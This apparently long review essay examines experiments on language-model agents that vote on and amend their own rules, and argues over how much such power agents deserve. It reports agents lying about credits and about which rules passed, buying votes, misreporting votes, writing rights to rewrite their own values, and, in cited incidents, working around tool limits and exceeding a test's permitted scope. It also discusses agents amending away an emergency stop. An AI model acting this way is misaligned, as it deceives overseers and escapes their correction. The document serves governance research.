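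People seem to value sanctions more than language-model agents do. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which human players voluntarily moved to groups that allowed sanctions. But sanctions may not do much for language-model agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but lowered the simulated agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. A group of such agents might lose nothing by leaving peer punishment out of its rules.

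### A constitution with a 70 per cent threshold

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave their agents far more time and freedom. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each of four towns used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town started with the same five-article constitution, which agents could amend through proposals at the town hall. Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out.

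Amendments needed 70 per cent support, but the paper describes the threshold in two ways. Article 1 of the constitution requires 70 per cent of all agents and counts the proposer as a vote in favour. In the description of the platform, the agents who are present vote on the proposal. If four agents are at the town hall, three votes might be enough under the platform description, while Article 1 always requires seven of the ten agents. The published examples fit Article 1, since each proposal passed with the proposer's vote and six others.

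It is less clear whether the 70 per cent threshold includes dead agents. In the mixed town only three agents survived, and if the dead had counted, no proposal could have passed after the fourth death. The survivors still got proposals approved while planning to replace lost members, which suggests that only living agents counted. With three agents left, 70 per cent means all three, so a rule meant to require a large majority came to require unanimity, though no one had amended it.

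| Town | Alive at the end | Articles added | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Most votes of any town, around 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Some proposals, no votes |

Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting procedure may inflate the approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once it had enough votes, so an opponent who arrived late never voted. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six that a proposer needed from others.

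The instructions also encouraged legislation. Agents had a need for "influence", which they could satisfy by getting proposals accepted, and one role's goal was to submit proposals at the highest rate in the town. But the prompt also told agents not to vote for everything, and the Claude agents still almost always voted in favor.

The number of articles a town adds does not measure whether its agents follow them. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but the credit ledger confirmed 18 cases in which its agents falsely told others that they had run out of credits, more than in any other town. Angelo's (2026) *Fortune* article on the study is titled *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, but Akkil and colleagues make no claim about how the models rank.

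Some agents made false claims about the rules. In the mixed town, one announced that Article 15 was in force after the voters had rejected it. Another voted on a proposal that failed, then stated 37 hours later that it had passed. Hart's remedy for this is a rule of recognition, and the agents had one, since anybody could look up the constitution. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades across all five towns.

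A hidden system agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carried out whatever the voters approved. It could amend the constitution, create or remove agents, and change simulation settings. When the mixed town approved creating a new resident called Lux, the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. Two of the survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The vote had produced an institutional fact without the intended physical change, a mismatch similar to those Marino and colleagues found between powers and abilities.

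### Forty constitutions for a nation of AIs

*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) studied only the drafting stage, so none of the rules took effect. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters, among them an idealist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character, the Hegemon. The characters made proposals, reacted to them and gave final arguments. The secretary then drafted a constitution, and the others voted on every clause. Across six model families, the sessions produced 627 clauses.

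The agents wrote 49 clauses about self-modification, meaning changes an agent makes to itself. Of these, 41 made it a right, four restricted it and none banned it. Such clauses appeared in three quarters of the sessions and in every model family. GPT-OSS wrote a right to modify one's "learning objectives, and value-alignment parameters". Mistral wrote a right for agents to "autonomously evolve their goals, values, and capabilities". One of the four restrictions prohibited self-modifying code that removes an agent's built-in ethical constraints.

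Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the models treated self-modification as a form of learning, which human law has no reason to forbid. The models did not set a boundary in any session between learning from experience and rewriting their own objectives. An agent's right to change itself does not give it the power to change the group's rules, but it affects how that power works. If four of the server's six agents may rewrite their goals overnight, a queue rule that had unanimous support on Monday could lose its majority on Tuesday even if nothing else on the server changed.

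These clauses are poor evidence of the models' preferences. Under the brief, the characters had to set out basic rights, duties to one another and absolute prohibitions for a nation of AIs, so a long list of rights is unsurprising. Humans appear in only 13 of the 40 constitutions, but in the brief they were visitors at most.

The procedure also influenced the results. The digital rights expert always spoke first, because the software loaded the characters alphabetically by file name. The expert supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a character, compared with about 15 per cent for most of the others. In two model families the Hegemon voted for every clause, though its role was to oppose the others. The secretary also misreported some votes, which in a working institution could have put a rejected clause into force.

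Ricaud and Galushko had other models draft some constitutions from the opening proposals alone and others from the debate that followed. Debate shifted the emphasis, for instance towards equality and away from transparency, but it did not make the clauses more novel. So Niranjani and colleagues' groups might not have thought of punishment even if they had been allowed to talk.

### Where the experiments agree

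In several of these experiments, agents wrote duties without deciding who would apply them. Of the 86 clauses about terminating an agent, only 18 specify who may do it, and 27 require due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to conduct it. The voting groups in the pool game adopted penalties that nobody could impose. In Hart's terms, these agents wrote primary rules and neglected rules of adjudication. Rehm's agents avoided the problem because their laws were programs that the simulation carried out. Another solution is to let each agent enforce the rule. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents vote on a shared limit in plain language, and each then judges for itself whether to punish those who exceed it.

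Procedural details also had large effects on which rules the agents adopted or supported. They included a preview that left out a future victim, the order in which files loaded and a single sentence about duty. The experimenters chose all of these. In a working system, someone who controls such details has influence over the rules, even without a vote.

Agents pass rules much more readily in some experiments than in others. In Rehm's main runs, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 enacted 17 per cent of the laws they proposed, while in Emergence World, agents running on its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour. Laws enacted and votes cast are different measures, but the gap is very wide and probably has more to do with what was at stake. A law about fish in Rehm's runs could cause a voter to starve, while an article on falsifiable claims in Emergence World carried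 no such risk.

Only *Internal vs. External* compares rules that agents make with rules that an outsider imposes, and it used a single model that is well behind the current best. Apart from Rehm's lone legislator, none of the four experiments varies how many votes a change requires. The agents in Emergence World could have proposed changing the 70 per cent threshold, since it was in the constitution, but none of the amendments that Akkil and colleagues describe did so. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a group of language-model agents would lower its threshold and some members would soon regret it, as happened with agent 2 in Artikis's run.

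### From simulated towns to deployed agents

Six companies' agents on a server would have instructions to finish their owners' jobs, and an agent that voted for its own removal would be failing its owner. The fishers in Rehm's lake had no owners, so the 91 per cent who accepted exile after one added sentence are weak evidence of how company agents would vote on their own removal. A company's instructions would also be much longer than one sentence and might conflict with one another.

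Most of the groups ran on a single model, whereas a shared server might host agents from several developers. Results from the mixed town suggest that this difference matters. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok-only town and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. An agent called Kade, running on Claude, committed no violations in the Claude-only town, but in the mixed town it threatened and twice robbed a neighbour who had burned down its home. The published results include only one mixed town, which is too few to show which combinations of models are safe.

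The agents also had few ways around the rules. In Rehm's game, laws could change only the fields that the software exposed, and an agent that disliked a law had no password to override it. Such a game can show what agents legislate when legislation is their only way to get what they want, but not whether an agent with access to the scheduler would still call a vote. Emergence World did allow theft and arson, and agents in some towns committed them often.

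The results about software carry over to other models more easily than the results about the models' character. A preview can miss the effects of a conditional rule no matter which model is voting, but an operator can also test each proposed rule on the busiest hour in last month's log and put both the preview and the test result on the ballot.

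## Should AI agents have the power to amend the norms that bind them?

An operator that tests every proposed rule and puts the results on the ballot still has to decide how much power the agents' vote has. It could treat the vote as advice or as final. It could also let four votes change the order of the queue, but not the rule that stops a hospital's job from waiting all night. Each arrangement gives the agents some power over their rules, but the arguments for and against giving them that power apply much better to some arrangements than to others.

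### Four powers and two kinds of norm

An agent with the power to propose can submit a change to whoever decides. Voting contributes to the decision, and ratifying makes it binding, as the chair's declaration did in Artikis's protocol. Repealing removes a rule already in force. A group can give each power to a different party. On the server, the agents might propose changes and vote on them, the operator might ratify them, and any agent's owner might be able to repeal a rule that has gone wrong.

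Repealing a ban on jobs reading another customer's files could do more damage than adding most new rules, even though repeal can look like the mildest of these powers because it imposes no new duty on anyone.

The ban and the queue rule also protect different parties. Nobody outside the group cares whether the server breaks ties by order of arrival or at random, and agents that choose badly bear the consequences themselves. The ban protects the customers whose files are on the server, who have no vote and may never hear that there was one. Some norms protect both groups. The order of the queue, for example, matters to outsiders if one of the jobs belongs to a hospital. Whoever sorts the rules into the two kinds therefore has a good deal of influence over what the agents may change.

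### The case for self-rule

Two practical arguments for letting agents amend their norms are local knowledge and speed. In *Internal vs. External*, the voting agents saw data on how their group was doing and were prompted to say which rules were counterproductive. They could propose to add, modify or repeal a rule, and had to explain why the change would help. That let them adapt to the pool that lost value.

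The other argument is moral. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, built by a company called OpenMind. Emma is subject to legal, political, economic and social rules like everyone else but has no effective way to help make them. OpenMind even prevents her from forming or expressing political views, because it wants a product that won't anger any users. The paper calls this "wrongful disenfranchisement". Rational agents with capacities like Emma's have a significant interest in having a say in arrangements that affect them, so denying her that say plausibly wrongs her.

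### The case against

The opposite view is that agents should never have this power, at least over norms that matter. James Madison gave one of the oldest arguments for this view in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), where he wrote that nobody should be a judge in their own cause because interest biases judgement. An agent that owes a fine for overrunning its time, for example, has a reason to vote for lower fines.

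Taken strictly, this would rule out most self-government. Farmers on an irrigation canal vote on rules about their own water, and Ostrom's evidence supports letting them. Their interests conflict, so each farmer watches the others. The agents on the server have the same reason to watch each other when a rule only divides hours among them, but not when they all gain at an outsider's expense. If all six agents would finish sooner without a slow privacy check, none of them has a reason to vote for keeping it.

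Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, borrows an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that weakens the objection further. People who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on the rules for reaching them, provided they choose the rules before they know how they will fare. For example, if a new queue rule takes effect next month, an agent that can't predict which jobs it will have has less reason to favour short ones. However, this doesn't protect customers, because the agents know in advance that they will never be the people whose files leak.

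An experiment could measure how much this matters. Researchers would have the same agents vote on rules that take effect immediately and rules that take effect later, including some that shift burdens onto outsiders, and compare the results with an operator's choices. Such an experiment could not determine how much harm to outsiders is acceptable in return for faster jobs, because that is a value judgment.

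Another worry is that nobody can be held responsible when agents from several companies make a rule together. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to assign responsibility. Under strict liability, developers or owners answer for what their agents do, even when it was unpredictable. Under a personhood model, agents either act on behalf of a principal or own resources they can use to meet their obligations. Ghoroghi points out that current regulation, including the EU's AI Act, certifies systems and providers one at a time. It has no provision for harm caused by interactions among agents that are each compliant.

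Suppose the agents vote four to two to drop a privacy check, and a customer's files leak. The law could hold all six owners liable, or the four whose agents voted in favour, or the operator that let agents vote. Any of these rules would work if it were chosen beforehand, so uncertainty about who is liable is a reason to deny a vote to any agent without an owner who accepts liability, more than a reason to reject voting. Trial runs with staged accidents could show whether investigators can trace a bad rule to those who made it, but whether a company should pay for a vote it could not have foreseen is a question of fairness.

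The most serious objection is that people might lose the ability to correct the system. Agents that can amend every norm can amend the one that lets the operator overrule them or shut them down. They could do this without being hostile. For example, they might forbid interrupting a job to make the server run more smoothly, which would also forbid an emergency stop. Unlike a bad queue rule, such a change could remove the means of undoing it.

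### Powers with limits

Most recent proposals fall between these two positions. *Living constitutions* (2026) deals with the written principles on which developers train a model. It keeps some foundational commitments relatively fixed, particularly those based on human rights and democratic values, and leaves operational provisions open to repeated public revision. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts under a constitution. Nobody can delete or demote Principles 0 to 4 of that constitution, and no code, prompt or "constitutional argument" may delay the operator's emergency stop.

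The simplest limit is to let agents propose changes but require a person to ratify them. This keeps much of the benefit of local knowledge, but it is slow, and the person may not be a good check. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) warns that agents might subtly nudge people towards approval, and that somebody has to detect and remove rules that switch off an agent's built-in safeguards. A person who receives fifty proposals a day will probably read few of them closely. The fishing experiments also showed that a ballot's wording can hide a lot, and a human approver reading the same summary would face the same problem.

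Expiry dates let agents change a rule before the operator reviews it. The agents could adopt a new queue order immediately, and the old order would return after a week unless the operator renewed the new one. The operator could then judge the new order by a week of results instead of a forecast. The agents could avoid this review by adopting the same order again each week, so readopting it would have to require the operator's approval. Expiry dates are a poor safeguard for changes to norms that protect outsiders, because files leaked under a loosened privacy rule stay public after the old rule returns.

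Public logs help with all of these, but only if somebody reads them. An operator that can see each change, who proposed it and what resulted can repeal the bad ones.

### A summer afternoon in an office building

Ghoroghi, an engineer at Cardiff University, proposes a design that combines several of these limits. It would set two tiers of rules for the agents from different companies that already help run heating, cooling and power use in buildings. Agents could change ordinary rules easily, but entrenched rules would be much harder to change. Commands would reach the equipment only through a verifier, a program independent of the agents.

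| Rule | How the parties can change it | What happens if an agent would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices stay between 21 and 26°C in summer | Logged consent; the tenants' agent may add up to one degree for compensated events | The verifier blocks the command |
| Occupied offices never exceed 28°C | Notice, consent of every class of party, and human sign-off | The verifier blocks the command |
| Cooling plant and peak power stay within safe or agreed limits | As for the 28-degree ceiling | The verifier blocks the command |
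| Carbon emissions stay within the building's allowance | As for the 28-degree ceiling | Auditors check the meters afterwards, with sanctions up to exclusion |

At 13:20 on a hot afternoon, the electricity grid's agent asks the building to cut demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00 to 16:00. The contract allows 60 seconds to commit. The building operator's agent proposes running the cooling water three degrees warmer, which would save 150 kilowatts. It offers more than the grid asked for because the payment rises with the saving. The tenants' agent agrees to raise the upper limit on indoor temperature from 26 to 27 degrees.

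The verifier simulates the plan with a simplified thermal model that it assumes is accurate to within one degree. The model predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor at 15:40, which is over the relaxed limit. With the one-degree margin, the figure is 28.5, which is also over the entrenched ceiling. The verifier rejects the plan at 13:20:19 and returns its reasons. The operator's agent then proposes a two-degree rise, with extra cooling from 13:30, to save the 120 kilowatts requested. The model now predicts 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the verifier accepts the new plan at 13:20:47.

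If the operator had thought the refusal was wrong, it could have appealed to an independent audit body, where people would have decided the case using the verifier's record of past errors. If the refusal had turned out to be the verifier's mistake, the operator would have been compensated.

The design answers a common objection to limited powers, that they are too slow. No person could have approved anything in time, but the tenants' agent could, because its role already included one degree of discretion. The example is hypothetical, however. Ghoroghi chose the one-degree margin for illustration and expects real buildings to need larger ones. With a margin of 1.5 degrees, the verifier would have refused the second plan as well.

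The example also shows how hard it is to limit agents to changing norms that concern only themselves. The comfort band is an ordinary rule, but it exists for the people in the offices. Ghoroghi grants that tenants will often have agents they did not commission, and that the 28-degree ceiling is "a political choice, not a physical constant". The rules don't limit how often the tenants' agent may use its discretion, or specify whether each extra degree counts from 26 or from the current limit. If it counts from the current limit, the agent could reach 28 in two steps, much as Artikis's agents could reach a distant rule set through two permitted changes. Here the entrenched ceiling would stop a third step.

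### Does an agent need moral standing to have a say?

The practical arguments for self-rule don't depend on whether agents have interests. If a network of thermostats set better limits than its operator, that would be a reason to give it some discretion even if it had no interests. If self-rule stopped working better, that reason would disappear, and these arguments would give no grounds for objecting on the agents' behalf.

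The moral argument does depend on what agents are, and Emma's case is persuasive because we assume she is like us. Many philosophers would ask whether an agent is sentient (has experiences that feel good or bad). In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) instead use a test from the political philosopher John Rawls. A person in Rawls's political sense has the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They do not believe that today's systems have these capacities, and expect future ones to acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in. The capacities also have to persist over a life, so a model instance that runs for only a few minutes is a doubtful candidate.

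If such systems existed, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses. People could add sentience to the definition of a person, abandon Rawls's definition, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons but rethink what humans and artificial persons owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons would differ from humans in their identity over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate. Even on this view, personhood would give an agent claims on others but would not show that those claims include a vote on the queue.

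Consent is a particular problem for agents because an agent may not stay the same over time. Ricaud and Galushko found rules on consent in 35 of the 40 constitutions they collected. They point out that human law assumes that whoever consents still exists afterward, which may not be true if a company rolls an agent back, copies it or rewrites it. An agent might vote for a rule and be running on a new model two days later. People also live under constitutions they never voted for, but they usually live long enough to campaign for an amendment.

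A more ordinary basis for an agent's vote is that it represents someone with interests. The agents of the six companies on the server can vote on the companies' behalf, just as a lawyer can vote at a shareholders' meeting without owning a share. If those whom a rule affects should help to shape it, the hospital's patients should also have a say, and their claim is stronger than any agent's.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call for research into whether an AI system has a stable sense of justice that survives updates and changes of instruction. Such research could answer that question, but no measurement can show whether a system should have a say in a rule because it has a sense of justice, because it is sentient, or simply because it is subject to the rule.

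### Are copies of one model independent voters?

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that cast votes on behalf of simulated people, which is close to what proxy agents would do. A Claude model run five times for each voter gave the same vote every time in more than 99 per cent of cases, compared with 84 to 90 per cent for Llama. Taking the majority of five runs left the error for the worst-represented group statistically indistinguishable from that of a single run. Five copies of a model voting for a company would therefore cast five votes but supply only one independent judgment.

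Mixing developers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

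effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, the server's six agents would be equivalent to about two, and adding more agents could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

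Other studies support this, though they disagree on whether a shared developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company had more similar errors, and that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider, and that mixing leading proprietary models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

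None of these studies had agents vote on rules for themselves. They are most comparable to votes on questions with a right answer, such as whether a new time limit will crash the server. When agents vote according to their owners' interests, six copies of one model can properly vote six different ways because their instructions differ. The danger is that all six overlook the same flaw in a proposal. Researchers could test this by giving copies with different owners a set of proposals, some with a hidden defect, and comparing them with a group of different models.

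*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that when AI agents vote in blockchain organisations, the results may reflect the preferences of a few model operators. It proposes capping AI's share of the total voting power. With a cap of one quarter, nine human votes would allow three agent votes. The size of the cap is a value judgement about how much say people should keep when agents are cheaper and more attentive voters. The cap also depends on people voting, and in Cardano most holders had not even delegated their votes.

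### Do limits hold if agents can amend them?

Those who hold a limited power can expand it in two steps if they can also amend its limits, as the majority did in Artikis's run. Changing Ghoroghi's entrenched rules requires human sign-off, but the published rules are not explicit about which procedure applies to changing the sign-off requirement. A person would have to agree to give up the veto if the requirement counts as entrenched, but the parties could remove it by logged consent if it counts as ordinary.

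A limit can also weaken without any amendment. In the office building, the verifier re-estimates its margin every week from its own errors. If the margin fell from 1.0 degree to 0.4, a plan with a predicted 27.5 degrees would pass the 28-degree ceiling, even though the ceiling's wording had not changed. Ghoroghi wants the margins open to audit and the institution's code under version control, because entrenchment doesn't protect a rule if someone can silently alter the software that enforces it. *Ouroboros* guards against similar drift by having several models review each change the agent makes to itself, and by requiring a separate review before anyone changes the limits on reviewing. If the reviewers' errors are as correlated as Kohli's judges' were, several approvals provide much less assurance than they appear to. A ban on deleting a principle also doesn't, by itself, prevent someone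 from adding an exception to it.

Agents may also get around a limit without changing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages, all with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports more serious behaviour in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, where Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

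These incidents show that a written limit is not enough, whoever has the power to amend it. However, none of them involved agents voting to change a rule, and the AISI test had cyber safeguards switched off. On the server, the operator should keep the scheduler's password from the agents even if they have full authority over the queue. With the password, they could change the queue without leaving a record of a vote.

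A long trial could show whether limits hold in practice. Some groups of agents could amend their limits and others could not, and all would face changing workloads. The researchers would count the useful changes that the fixed limits blocked and the steps by which the amendable ones widened. A finding of no widening would still be weak evidence about more capable agents, which might find ways to widen their limits that these agents had missed. How much risk of losing control is worth taking for a faster server is a value judgement, and the people who would bear that risk have a stronger claim to make it than the agents do. An artificial person like Emma would complicate this, because a permanent human veto over the rules she lives under would restrict someone who has claims of her own.
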